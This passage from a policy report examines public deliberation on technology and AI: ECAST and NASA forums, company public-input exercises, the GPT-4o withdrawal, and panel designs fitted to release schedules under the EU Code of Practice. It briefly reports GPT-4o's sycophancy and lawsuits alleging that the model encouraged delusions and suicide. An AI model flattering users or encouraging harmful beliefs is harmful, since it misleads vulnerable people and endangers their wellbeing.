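
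### What the participants thought of it

Powell and colleagues studied the 14 people who took part in the forum at Madison, Wisconsin. In the 13 surviving interviews, everyone said they had felt heard and comfortable in the face-to-face meetings. Only five said so without qualification about the online sessions, which many participants found chaotic. With all six sites online together, the organisers let only some participants write at a time. One Madison participant pointed out that nobody could take over a discussion while being "only chat-active one-sixth of the time".

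The more serious complaint was about limits on what people could discuss. In two of the online sessions, participants posted more than 40 comments and questions about the environment, health and safety, and moderators repeatedly told them these were too broad or off the topic of human enhancement. A Native American participant from Arizona asked how tribes that rely on medicinal plants could object if nanotechnology polluted their land. She later wrote, "I give up trying to explain".

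The briefing included little about environmental health and safety risks, perhaps because the Arizona centre had dropped that research when its budget shrank. Three of the six final reports still included environmental concerns. The participants had enough control to write about what mattered to them, but they got less help from experts than they had asked for.

These interviews are also limited because Madison's participants were unusually well educated. The interviewers had also run the meetings, which may have discouraged participants from criticizing the face-to-face sessions. But the wider survey supports the complaint about the online format, since the share who preferred face-to-face deliberation rose from 33 to 70 percent across all sites.

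Guston accepts that concerns about the online sessions and the burden on participants are reasonable, but maintains that the deliberation was of high quality and gave later organisers something to build on. Philbrick and Barandiaran, who helped to run the California site, likewise call it a proof of concept in *The National Citizens' Technology Forum* (2009). This counters the claim that such an exercise cannot work in a country as large as the United States, but it doesn't address the complaint about moderators. That complaint is about who decides what is relevant, so better technology would not fix it.

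ECAST's one-day format is much less demanding for participants, but it leaves them less time to learn and reconsider. ECAST's virtual sessions during the COVID-19 pandemic reached people over a wider area, but they still needed facilitators and note-takers, and the organisers judged them a poor substitute for meeting in person. Cobb questions whether long deliberation is necessary at all, since nobody had properly compared it with cheaper ways of informing people and asking their views.

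*The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement* notes that the forum had no formal link to policymakers' decisions, although organisers had told recruits that the aim was to produce recommendations for policymakers. The organisers promised only to circulate the reports, and some organisers briefed a congressional group on nanotechnology a year later. Most Madison participants doubted that their report would have any effect or were unsure whether it would. Across the six sites, people left feeling more capable of taking part in politics but slightly less confident that doing so would change anything. Cobb thinks the lack of a link to policy probably explains this loss of confidence.

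### NASA's asteroid forums

NASA's forums did have a decision to inform. In July 2013, NASA asked outsiders for ideas about its Asteroid Initiative, and ECAST proposed asking the public. The resulting agreement required NASA to stay involved throughout, so its staff helped design the deliberations. In 2014, 186 people took part at two sites, and ECAST also ran an online deliberation. Organisers screened out space experts and advocates more strictly than in their first project, and NASA experts answered questions by video link.

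By then, NASA was already planning a mission to capture asteroid material and bring it close to the Moon. It still had to choose between bagging a small asteroid whole and taking a boulder from a larger one. Participants could compare the two methods, but ECAST did not give them the option of rejecting both. Kaplan and colleagues concede that the exercise's framing was too narrow because of NASA's priorities.

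Participants almost unanimously preferred the boulder method, which would also develop technology for voyages to Mars and help to protect the Earth from asteroids. NASA chose it in March 2015. Kaplan and colleagues report that the forums' results formed part of NASA's decision process, but acknowledge that the choice depended on many technical factors. The agreement between participants and NASA is therefore weak evidence that the forums influenced the agency, which might have made the same choice anyway. The US government cancelled the mission in 2017, before it flew.

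NASA's managers wanted to know how people reached their preferences, so ECAST added written explanations, observers' notes and transcripts to its usual votes. The managers found this record useful when critics suggested that the public favoured one option because it had misunderstood the technology, because they could point to what participants had said at the tables.

The best evidence of influence concerns planetary defence, the work of finding dangerous asteroids and preventing an impact. NASA had not set out to ask about it, but participants emphasised it more strongly than expected. At a public event in March 2018, a NASA official said that this emphasis had influenced the agency's decision to create an office for planetary defence.

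Such a specific claim from inside the institution is rare for a public deliberation. But the official made it several years later, and NASA had other reasons to act. A meteor explosion over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk had injured more than a thousand people in February 2013, and in September 2014 NASA's inspector general had criticised the agency's management of its work on asteroid hazards. The forums may have strengthened a case that others were already making. To show more, someone would have had to record what NASA's managers intended before the forums and ask them afterwards what had changed.

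### Influence and independence

A later case has a clearer result. In 2019, ECAST held deliberations on driverless vehicles in Boston, Phoenix and Washington, and invited other cities to use the same materials at their own expense. Buffalo, New York, accepted, and its regional transport council hosted a forum that August with one session on local questions. The council used that session's results directly in its strategic planning for automated vehicles. Kaplan and colleagues don't identify which parts of the plan changed, but the council had paid for the forum, helped write the questions and had a plan in which to use the results.

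Results were used less consistently where organisers left uptake to others. Some local planning authorities used the results of an eight-city project on how communities could prepare for extreme weather, but many did not. ECAST had fully designed and scheduled five deliberations on nuclear waste for the US Department of Energy, but a change of administration led to their cancellation before they produced any results.

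In 2017, Harvard scientists were planning an outdoor experiment on solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the Earth by reflecting more sunlight into space. They asked ECAST to run a deliberation on the experiment. ECAST worried that the exercise would serve to win acceptance for it, so it found independent funding and organised a broader deliberation on how to govern such research, in which participants could say that the research should not happen at all. The organisers believe this made the process more rigorous and legitimate, but they could not trace any effect on decisions.

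According to Kaplan and colleagues, organisers who work closely with a decision-maker are more likely to influence the decision, but also more likely to accept the decision-maker's view of the options. Their experience suggests that results are most useful when a project has a direct connection to a decision and a supporter inside the institution. All of these accounts come from the organisers, who had an interest in finding that their results were used, so their reports of failure are more persuasive than their reports of success.

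### Opening up and closing down

Andy Stirling's distinction between "opening up" and "closing down" a decision helps to explain what a deliberation should produce. A deliberation closes down a decision by narrowing the options to a single recommendation. It opens up a decision by setting out several defensible options, explaining which values and assumptions favour each, and including possibilities that the sponsor had left out. In *Towards Innovation Democracy?*, Stirling (2014) argues that debates about innovation too often focus on "yes or no?" and "how fast?", when "which way?", "what alternatives?", "who says?" and "why?" matter more.

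Participation can open up a debate or close it down. The 2008 forum let people raise a wide range of concerns but required each group to agree on one report. NASA's forums closed down the choice between two ways of capturing an asteroid, but the participants' recorded reasons opened up debate about the mission's purpose.

A company about to release an AI model would find a panel's judgements about the choices the company really has more useful than a general statement that AI should be safe and well regulated. A bare vote on whether to release the model would be clearer than such a statement but would discard most of what the panel had learned. With Astra, a panel could have considered whether OpenAI should delay public access until hospitals and small software firms had the model's defensive tools. Its members might have accepted an earlier release if those organisations received other help,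 and a minority might have rejected an earlier release on any terms. The company would then know which conditions mattered to people, and why.

An open-ended report also makes it easier for a company to pick the parts that suit it. A single recommendation is easier to ignore openly but harder to misrepresent, and outsiders can easily check whether the company followed it. A panel could get some of the advantages of both formats by voting on each option, including not releasing the model, and publishing the votes together with any conditions and the reasons for dissent. The company would need to agree in advance to answer each point publicly, because otherwise outsiders could not tell whether the panel had affected the decision.

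## Public input on AI: what people said and which decisions it reached

AI companies began to ask the public for formal advice in 2023, usually without promising to respond to it. OpenAI came closest in a project run by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that designs ways for large groups to make decisions about technology. OpenAI agreed to be a "committed audience", meaning it would meet some of the participants, consider the results and respond to them.

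### Ranking risks for OpenAI

In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked 1,000 Americans what they wanted to "make sure" of in making AI safe for the public (*Participatory AI Risk Prioritization*, 2023). The sample matched the census on age, sex, income and region. Participants used a "wiki survey", in which people repeatedly choose the better of two answers and can add their own. An answer's score reflects how often it was chosen. The top score was 67, which means roughly that the answer won two of every three comparisons.

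CIP wrote 92 of the 136 answers and participants wrote the other 44, including all of the top five. The highest-ranked answer was that people should fully understand AI, because "over reliance on something they don't understand is a huge concern". The second was that AI should be sufficiently regulated. A proposal to get rid of regulations and let AI "run wild" came last, with a score of 20.

When CIP sorted the answers into 15 categories, the top three were oversight, understanding and governance. Misuse came fourth, ahead of every other specific danger. CIP concluded that people cared more about good governance than about any single risk. The question may have encouraged this result, because asking people what they want to make sure of invites them to propose precautions. CIP also removed statements it could not act on, including one that humanity should not be "dabbling in AI" at all,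 so the ranking can't show how many people would have preferred to do without the technology.

Six participants then met OpenAI staff. One, who used ChatGPT daily, compared it to satellite navigation, which has left people less able to find their way unaided. She feared AI would weaken independent thinking in the same way, and added, "I see myself falling into that same trap." CIP recommended that companies test for over-reliance, monitor models after release, show that they enforce their usage rules and create lasting forums for public input.

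In its reply, OpenAI agreed that over-reliance needed more thorough evaluation, listed work it was already doing, and promised research in line with the recommendations. It did not say whether it accepted each recommendation, and it set no date for any of them.

Andresen (2023) wrote in *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, an article on OpenAI's forum, that the exercise would inform "model evaluations and release criteria". There is little sign that it did. OpenAI's later tests for emotional reliance followed the sycophancy episode and came out of its work with clinicians. They also cover only some of what participants meant by reliance, which included losing skills and trusting wrong answers. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its pre-release checks, although participants had wanted companies to prevent disinformation.

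### Writing rules for Claude

Anthropic also worked with CIP in 2023, on Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) explains that about 1,000 Americans, roughly representative by age, sex, income and region, were asked to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They could vote on proposed rules or add new ones. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

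The voting took place on Polis, an open-source platform that groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that every group supports. Its consensus score multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. If 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of another agree with a statement, it scores 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. A statement that 99 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second support scores only about 0.40. The second statement scores lower even if the first group is large enough to give it more support overall, so a large group cannot simply outvote a small one.

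Anthropic could train a model on the results because it already used constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares two possible answers, picks the one that better fits a written principle, and learns from many such choices. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into principles and trained one model on them and another on Anthropic's own list. The two lists shared about half of their ideas. The public's list put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

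*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than the comparison model on nine social dimensions, such as age and religion. The two did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness, so training a model on the public's principles need not make it less capable. But the researchers decided which statements to drop or merge and how to phrase the principles, so the model reflected their judgement as well as the public's.

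That model remained an experiment, but in March 2024 Anthropic added a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution it used for Claude 3 and credited the exercise as its source. This is unusually clear evidence that a company used public input. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains the reasoning behind Claude's intended behaviour, which makes any later influence of the 2023 votes harder to trace.

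### Checking OpenAI's Model Spec

After funding ten outside teams to test democratic processes, OpenAI formed a Collective Alignment team in January 2024 to continue this research. The team would collect public input and work on "encoding" it into OpenAI's products (quoted in OODA Loop). In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI released early results from pilot studies with about 1,000 people. These studies informed some of the changes it made to the Model Spec that February.

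For a larger, later study, *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person reviewed five to 20 requests on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. Participants did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Spec.

On average, people agreed with the model's ranking about 80 percent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. The agreement rate is weaker evidence of public approval than it appears, because OpenAI chose the requests and the model that interpreted the Spec had already learned from data on human preferences.

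OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into new rules. In one, a researcher read people's reasons and drafted changes. In the other, an AI model drafted changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. The researcher noticed that people would want a chatbot to recognise indirect hints of suicidal intent, a point the automated method missed. Staff then reviewed the proposals against OpenAI's safety policy and product plans, but nobody showed the final versions to the participants.

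OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the results, gives an example of each outcome. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience, regardless of the politician or party. It declined to allow more content tailored to particular people, which many participants had wanted, because of the danger of large-scale political targeting. This is a good reason to overrule a survey, since someone judging a single tailored message has no reason to consider how ten million of them would affect an election.

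A large share of participants also supported erotica for consenting adults, and OpenAI deferred the decision. Its expert council on well-being later opposed the idea. The participants and the council disagreed partly because the participants had not weighed erotica against children's safety or emotional reliance. If OpenAI had brought some participants together with the council, each side would have had to answer the other's reasons.

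### Two deliberations with less to change

Meta chose a method closer to participatory technology assessment. In October 2023, the company and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a Community Forum on generative AI with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants read a briefing, discussed it in small groups online, questioned experts, and answered the same survey before and after. They considered how chatbots should give advice and behave towards people. Most accepted chatbots that seem human or draw on past conversations, provided users know about it. In 2024, a second forum, on AI agents, took place in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey.

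No published account appears to link either forum to a particular Meta model or release. Outsiders would also have struggled to find an effect on the models' rules. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), Meta, like Google DeepMind and xAI, had no detailed public specification of its models' behaviour in November 2025. OpenAI at least had a document that people could compare before and after participants gave their input.

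No company backed the US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence. *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) describes how researchers randomly selected 40 adults from 21 states, who met by video over eight days. Eight computer scientists and ethicists explained how AI works, how governments regulate it, and how it uses browsing histories, health records, images of faces and administrative data.

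The participants saw benefits in medical diagnosis and facial recognition but worried about errors, privacy and discrimination. More of them blamed harm on developers and the organisations that use AI than on individual users. Most wanted government agencies and courts, rather than developers, to decide who is accountable. They agreed that an AI system does serious harm if it violates people's rights, even when it is "technically correct".

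Nearly all of them felt able to explain AI to someone else by the end, which counters the claim that the subject is too technical for lay people. But no one was waiting for their advice to make a decision. Zhang, who led the project, recommended that agencies use such assemblies in future and that public bodies fund them to keep them independent of companies.

### More people, broader questions

In 2026, Anthropic published results from far larger groups of people, gathered through interviews and a survey. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* describes the interview study, in which an AI questioned 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages within a week. It asked what they wanted from AI, whether AI had provided that and what they feared, and adapted its follow-up questions to their answers. Anthropic then used Claude to classify the conversations.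 The interviewees already used Claude, so the study provides little evidence about people who avoid AI.

Anthropic surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 for its Public Record and published the results in June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Job loss was the most common fear in every state, and 64 percent of respondents overall shared it. Cognitive dependency, or relying on AI to think, came second at 56 percent. Almost half of respondents put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI.

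OpenAI concentrated on making further use of its 2025 study. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released 986 of the study's requests with about 15,000 criteria for a good answer, many of them in participants' own words. One request came from an imaginary manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without getting sued. On average, participants favoured both an answer that stated a clear moral objection and one that kept a neutral, non-judgemental tone. A shorter version of the data keeps at most four compatible criteria for each request. For this request it omits both of those criteria, so it doesn't show that participants' wishes conflicted.

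In a follow-up with 982 people, individuals preferred the answer that scored higher on these criteria a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Hitzig and colleagues offer the data for studying disagreement and diagnosing models' behaviour, not as instructions that OpenAI must follow.

None of these studies asked people to judge a release, but polls have asked about the speed of development. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports a September poll in which half of US voters said AI was moving too fast. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites another in which 63 percent of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. Respondents to such polls give first reactions, which briefing and discussion might change. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People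 Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes putting the question to a citizens' assembly independent of both companies and governments.

### What people fear and what companies test

The dangers that people name overlap only in part with those that can hold up a release under the companies' safety frameworks.

| Public concern | Evidence | Nearest company category | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of AI | First of 15 categories in CIP's ranking | Loss of control; misaligned systems | Partial: participants also wanted monitoring by outsiders |
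| Misuse | Highest-ranked specific risk in CIP's exercise | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation | Strong for weapons and hacking, weak for scams and hate speech |
| AI "taking over" | Sixth of 15 categories in CIP's ranking | Loss of control; AI that automates research | Strong |
| Relying on AI that people do not understand | Top statement in CIP's exercise | None | Gap |
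| Cognitive dependency | 56% in Anthropic's survey | None | Gap |
| Job loss | 64% in Anthropic's survey | None | Gap |

The gaps mostly concern slow harms, which OpenAI's criteria for tracked risks tend to exclude. The same gaps also appear across different methods of gathering public input. For example, participants in CIP's roundtable, the people who wrote stories about their future with chatbots, and more than half of the Americans in Anthropic's survey worried about the loss of critical thinking.

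The order of concerns is less dependable. CIP's category for social and economic effects, which includes jobs, ranked ninth of 15, but job loss topped Anthropic's list two years later. Opinion may have changed as AI improved, but the questions also differed. People asked about safety may not think of unemployment, even if they fear it most. A company that relied on either result alone would get the priorities wrong.

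A gap in the table does not always call for a new capability threshold. Testing a single model cannot establish how many jobs it will eliminate, because that depends on what employers do and on competing models. Over-reliance is easier to study before release. CIP suggested measuring how often people accept a false statement from a chatbot compared with the same statement from a human, and a developer could run that experiment in a few weeks.

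### Why participation has stayed at the margins

For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine people who worked at commercial AI companies and three outside experts about public participation between September 2022 and January 2023. The practitioners generally thought participation was good for society, and some thought it was good for business. But most could describe methods they had heard of more easily than methods they had used. When companies consulted outsiders, they usually chose experts.

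The interviewees described several barriers:

- **Cost.** Participation takes time, money and skills that few technical teams have, and its value is hard to quantify.
- **Isolation.** Nobody clearly had responsibility for it, so individuals ran separate projects that their companies did not reward.
- **Fear of exploitation.** Some staff held back because they did not want to use disadvantaged groups to improve the company's image.
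- **Secrecy.** Companies saw little benefit in publishing what they had done, and some regarded the methods as commercially sensitive.
- **Lack of context.** People find it easier to comment on a particular product than on a general-purpose model with countless uses.

One interviewee recalled an instruction to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Groves and colleagues conclude that companies' piecemeal approach gave participants no decision-making power and had little lasting effect on the companies.

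The evidence behind that conclusion is narrow. The researchers sent 47 personal invitations and got 12 interviews, three interviewees did not allow quotation, and some large developers are missing. But people already interested in participation were more likely to accept, so the sample probably overstates how common participation was. In a longer version of the study for policymakers, Groves (2023) adds that Microsoft and Meta had recently closed ethics and responsible innovation teams that might otherwise have done this work.

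Most of the interviews also took place before the companies' best-known exercises. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have published their methods and much of their data, and each has changed at least one rule in response to public input. But the conclusion about power still holds. *Participatory AI* (Davies, Colom and colleagues, 2025) describes a scale from processes that only inform a decision to those with binding results, and places the early company experiments at the lower end. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists public feedback among the things that prompt changes, but staff from across the company give final approval.

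The lack of context may matter less for release decisions than for the research projects Groves and colleagues discussed. A model nearly ready for release has known abilities, proposed safeguards and an intended group of users, so a panel would have something specific to consider.

### Which decisions the advice reached

The exercises had very different decisions within reach, and only some had an effect that outsiders can trace.

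| Exercise | What it could influence | Traceable effect |
|---|---|---|
| CIP and OpenAI, 2023 | Risk priorities and, as a stated aim, release criteria | A public reply |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Wording of model rules | A principle on disability rights for Claude 3 |
| Meta's forums, 2023 and 2024 | Default behaviour of chatbots and agents | None identified |
| US Public Assembly | Government policy in general | None identified |
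| OpenAI's Model Spec study, 2025 | Wording of rules, default behaviour and product policy | Clearer rules on political content |
| CoVal, 2026 | Measurement of default behaviour | A public dataset |
| Anthropic's interviews and survey, published in 2026 | The company's picture of public hopes and fears | None identified |

The changes to company rules that can be traced to these exercises all concern how a model behaves. None of the exercises appears to have delayed a model's release, restricted who could use it, or changed the tests it had to pass. Companies may have used the advice in ways they did not disclose, but participants cannot tell whether they did.

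The way companies separate their policies helps to explain the pattern. OpenAI invites public input on its Model Spec, which it describes as separate from the Preparedness Framework that governs whether it can release a model. Even within the Model Spec, OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt the public's changes to rules with more authority, which prevent catastrophic misuse and which users cannot override.

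Beginning with behaviour also makes practical sense. Anyone can compare two answers from a chatbot, and a company can correct a badly worded rule in the next update. It is harder for lay people to assess whether a model could help build a biological weapon, and some of the evidence is too dangerous to publish. These reasons apply much less to other parts of a release, such as how much notice users get or who gets access first.

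The erotica plan was closer to a release decision than the other subjects because it concerned whether adults could use a new feature, but public support did not determine the outcome. In another case, members of the public did change which model people could use, without being asked for input.

### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day without warning. Many users objected. Some had built their work routines around the older model, and others described losing it as losing a friend. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that paying subscribers could keep using it. They got it back within days, but users of the free version did not. Altman later said it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw a model that people depended on.

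This case shows that public input can change a release decision, because OpenAI reversed a decision about whether a model was available and to whom. But the input was a protest, and it worked at least partly because subscribers could cancel. Nobody had selected the protesters to represent anyone else or given them evidence to consider.

The earlier public exercises gave little warning of emotional attachment to chatbots or of sycophancy. In CIP's ranking, a statement about people becoming overly attached to chatbots as romantic partners or friends scored 37, which put it in the bottom five of 136 statements. The bottom five also included a statement about models that repeat what a user will agree with, the fault that OpenAI had to correct in GPT-4o in April 2025. The printed version of this second statement lacks the word "not", so voters may have rejected it because of the error. Still,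 people in the representative samples of 2023 had little experience of either problem.

A small panel might also have included nobody attached to the model. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, it reported that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day. If one person in a thousand belongs to a group, a random panel of 100 has about a 10 percent chance of including any of them, and a sample of 1,000 about 63 percent. The group was probably larger in August 2025, before people had spent six months with newer models, but random selection is still a poor way to find a small number of people with an intense interest.

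Ordinary user research is much better at this, and OpenAI had already found the attachment that way. Its August 2024 safety document for GPT-4o described early testers using language that suggested a bond, such as "This is our last day together." In March 2025, a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found that emotional use of ChatGPT was rare overall but concentrated in a small group of heavy users, who were more likely to call it a friend. Outside the company, some users of the chatbot app Replika had already described grief when it removed erotic role-play in February 2023.

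OpenAI therefore had most of the information and seems not to have applied it to the withdrawal. Interviewing a few dozen heavy users about what they would lose would probably have been enough. The company could also have hidden GPT-4o from a small group of volunteers for a week and watched their reactions. Either method would have been faster and cheaper than a citizens' panel.

User research can't settle whether the company should give attached users what they want. Lawsuits filed in California in November 2025 alleged that GPT-4o had encouraged delusions and, in some cases, suicide. The warmth that users missed may have been part of the danger for some people. The protesters spoke for those who wanted the model back, but not for people it had harmed or for their families. A panel that heard from all of them could have discussed how much notice to give, how to support people who depended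 on the model, and whether it should return at all. OpenAI made its promise to subscribers within about a day, which left no time to consult anyone else.

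## Fitting public assessment into a release schedule

OpenAI decided to bring back GPT-4o in about a day. Companies take longer over planned releases, but still far less time than a public deliberation needs. On November 18, 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which ranked ahead of Neon, less than 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra.

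Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks, until January, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). ECAST, the US network that ran NASA's asteroid forums, needs at least 18 months for a full deliberation, 13 times as long as that delay.

### An illustrative calendar

Suppose a company releases a model every six weeks and organisers can finish a public assessment in nine months. Both figures are illustrative, and the second is optimistic because it is half of ECAST's minimum. The company would release six or seven models during the assessment, or 13 if the assessment took 18 months. At Google DeepMind's pace that autumn, it would release about 22 even in nine months.

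By the time a panel reported on one model, the company would have released several newer ones. To report on every model, organisers would have to start a new assessment every six weeks and run six or seven at once.

Money is a smaller obstacle. ECAST has received about $1 million per subject. If each forum cost roughly that much, a company with eight or nine releases a year would spend about $9 million annually, which a frontier developer could afford. But it would also need to recruit 700 to 900 people a year, and the reports would still arrive too late, however much it spent.

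The calculation treats all releases alike, although many change little. Neon scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's index of model ability, one point more than Gemini 4 Carbon, and cost about 17 percent less per task. A panel would find little to discuss in the extra point. The lower price might matter more, because it would let more people use the same abilities, including some who would misuse them. If the company sent only its important releases to a panel, it would also decide which ones were important.

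### Three designs

Organisers could hold a forum on each release, keep a trained panel on call, or ask a panel to deliberate periodically on the rules that every release must follow. The times below are illustrative estimates.

| | Release forum | Standing panel | Rules panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Test results, safeguards and launch plan for one model | A short version of the same material, after earlier training | Scenarios, past release decisions, evidence on harms and benefits |
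| Output | Recommendations on that model | A quick opinion, with votes and dissent | Criteria for future releases, with reasons and dissent |
| Time | Nine months | One to two weeks per question | Nine months, then a yearly review |
| Confidentiality | High: about 100 people learn of an unreleased model | High, but for a smaller group | Low: organisers can publish most of the material |
| Point of entry | Between testing and executive approval | Between testing and executive approval | When the company reviews its safety framework |

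A release forum gives participants a specific model to judge, which makes their advice easy to apply. Organisers could shorten the process, but the 2008 forum on human enhancement took about a month, not counting the time spent recruiting participants and writing the briefing. In a six-week release cycle, that would leave about two weeks for everything else. The forum would also have to start before the company had finished testing, so participants would begin without the most important evidence.

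A standing panel solves part of this problem by learning the basics in advance. An organiser might draw 60 people by lot, train them over several weekends and call on 20 for each question. With Astra, such a panel would have had 27 days between OpenAI's first warning and the release, enough for two weekend meetings. But OpenAI did not announce that its safeguards were sufficient until two days before the release, so the panel would have had to give its opinion without that evidence or ask the company to wait.

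Panel members who hear from the same company staff for a year may also start to see the options as the staff do. Verma and Williams describe a similar danger in nuclear regulation, where regulators without enough organisational, financial and legal separation from the industry have ended up serving it. A separate funder and short terms for panel members would help, though short terms would mean training new members more often.

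In the German-speaking region of Belgium, a permanent council of 24 citizens chosen by lot has picked subjects for larger, temporary citizens' assemblies since 2019. The regional parliament must give reasons if it rejects an assembly's recommendations. The council keeps track of what happened to earlier advice, while people new to the subject make the judgements.

A rules panel does not have to keep pace with model releases, because the questions it answers change more slowly than the models. It could consider how much risk is acceptable after safeguards, who should get access first, and which benefits can justify a risk. The companies' frameworks leave much of this open. A view on whether hospitals should get defensive tools before the general public, for example, still applies when a company replaces one model with another.

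The disadvantage is that someone, usually the company, would have to apply a general rule to a case the panel never saw. Views can also change with experience, as the low ranking of emotional attachment to chatbots in 2023 suggests. A rules panel would need to meet again regularly, and a few former members could stay on call for unforeseen questions. This combination suits the release schedule best because it reserves quick consultation for the cases that need it.

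### One full cycle

A rules panel could combine foresight, engagement and integration. In a hypothetical example, the panel considers who should get access first to a model that is very good at finding software flaws.

1. **Months 1 and 2: scenarios.** Independent researchers hold focus groups, then write four short stories about the next 18 months with help from the company's security staff and people who run hospital computers. In one story, defenders get the model a month before the public. In another, small hospitals get it early but employ nobody who can use it. The other two describe abilities arriving well ahead of the forecasts and a rival releasing an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.
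2. **Months 3 to 5: deliberation.** An outside organiser draws 100 people by lot. They read a briefing, question experts, including critics of the company, and meet over two weekends. They vote 71 to 29 that essential services should have a model's defensive tools for at least 30 days before a general release. Of the 29, 12 oppose any general release of such a model and 17 think 30 days is too long.
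3. **Month 6: translation.** Two social scientists work inside the company but remain employees of a university. They try out the panel's criterion on past releases and notice that an offer of access does nothing for a hospital without security staff. They turn the criterion into questions for the release review: which services have actually used the tools, for how long, what help did the others get, and what would another two weeks achieve? Several panel members check that the questions reflect what they meant.
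4. **Months 7 to 9: the company's answer.** The company accepts, rejects or amends each criterion in writing and explains why. It accepts the head start for essential services but cuts it to 21 days, arguing that attackers will soon have a rival's model. It publishes its answer beside the panel's report and adds the amended rule to its safety framework.
5. **The following year: use.** The company releases eight or nine models. For most of them, staff need only confirm that the model is no better at hacking than the last one. For one, they report that essential services had their 21 days, but only 40 of the 200 invited organisations used the tools. The executives still decide, and the company publishes the answers.
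6. **Return to the panel.** Half of the original members and an equal number of new ones compare the answers with the criteria. They conclude that technical help would have done more good than extra days, and they rewrite the rule.

About six models would reach the public in the first nine months, before any of the panel's criteria applied. This delay would happen only once, because the existing criteria would stay in force during later reviews.

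The written record would make uptake easier to trace than in most of the earlier exercises. Outsiders could follow the 30-day criterion through the company's amendment to its effect on a particular release. They could see that the company had shortened the period and that 40 organisations had benefited rather than 200, and they could check whether its rival had released a comparable model.

The panel could most easily lose influence during translation. If staff replaced "have used the tools" with "have received an invitation", all 200 organisations would count and the company would appear to have fully met the criterion. Panel members should therefore approve the final wording, and the social scientists need the right to publish any disagreement. The social scientists could also use the STIR practice of asking about alternatives, so that executives would consider a partial release or extra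 help for hospitals before approving or refusing the launch.

The company might also treat the questions as paperwork. Keeping them few would help, as would choosing some that can produce an embarrassing answer.

### What the EU's code allows

A company would not have to invent every step of this procedure. In the EU, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can meet their AI Act duties for models that pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. The European Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the few companies that provide such models. Signing is optional, and *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show compliance in other ways.

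The Code's firmest requirements concern foresight. Signatories must develop scenarios for each systemic risk they identify and use them to model how the harm could occur. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on combined forecasts and surveys. The required scenarios resemble threat models more than the stories in a scenario workshop, because they analyse a danger the company has already identified. A company could still ask members of the public to help write them.

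The Code includes public participation among eight suggested ways to gather information that doesn't come from testing the model itself. Alongside methods such as web searches, literature reviews, forecasting and expert panels, it lists "lay interviews, surveys, community consultations, or other participatory research methods". The list begins with "such as" and joins its last items with "and/or", so a company may choose literature reviews and market analyses and never speak to a lay person. The Code presents participatory methods mainly as a way to learn how models affect people, including vulnerable groups, and does not suggest asking those people whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

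Under the Code, the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and must justify them. It could cite a rules panel's conclusions in that justification, which would be the most direct use of such a panel. The company must also state in its framework whether outside input influences decisions to proceed with a model and, if so, through what process.

Before placing a model on the market, a signatory sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining how it made the decision. Samwald and colleagues require the signatory to report "whether and how" independent evaluators informed the decision, but only "whether" other outside input did. A company that consulted no members of the public could comply by reporting that it received no such input. A company that did consult a panel could attach its written answers, but the report goes to the AI Office, so the company would have to publish the answers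 separately for panel members to see them.

The Code's timetable suits a rules panel. Signatories must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, taking into account how they expect to develop and release models over the next 12. They must reassess sooner if they have reason to think the framework is no longer adequate, and that would be a sensible time to recall former panel members. A company must confirm its framework at least two weeks before placing a model on the market, so criteria the panel delivered in the final days before release would come too late to shape the framework.

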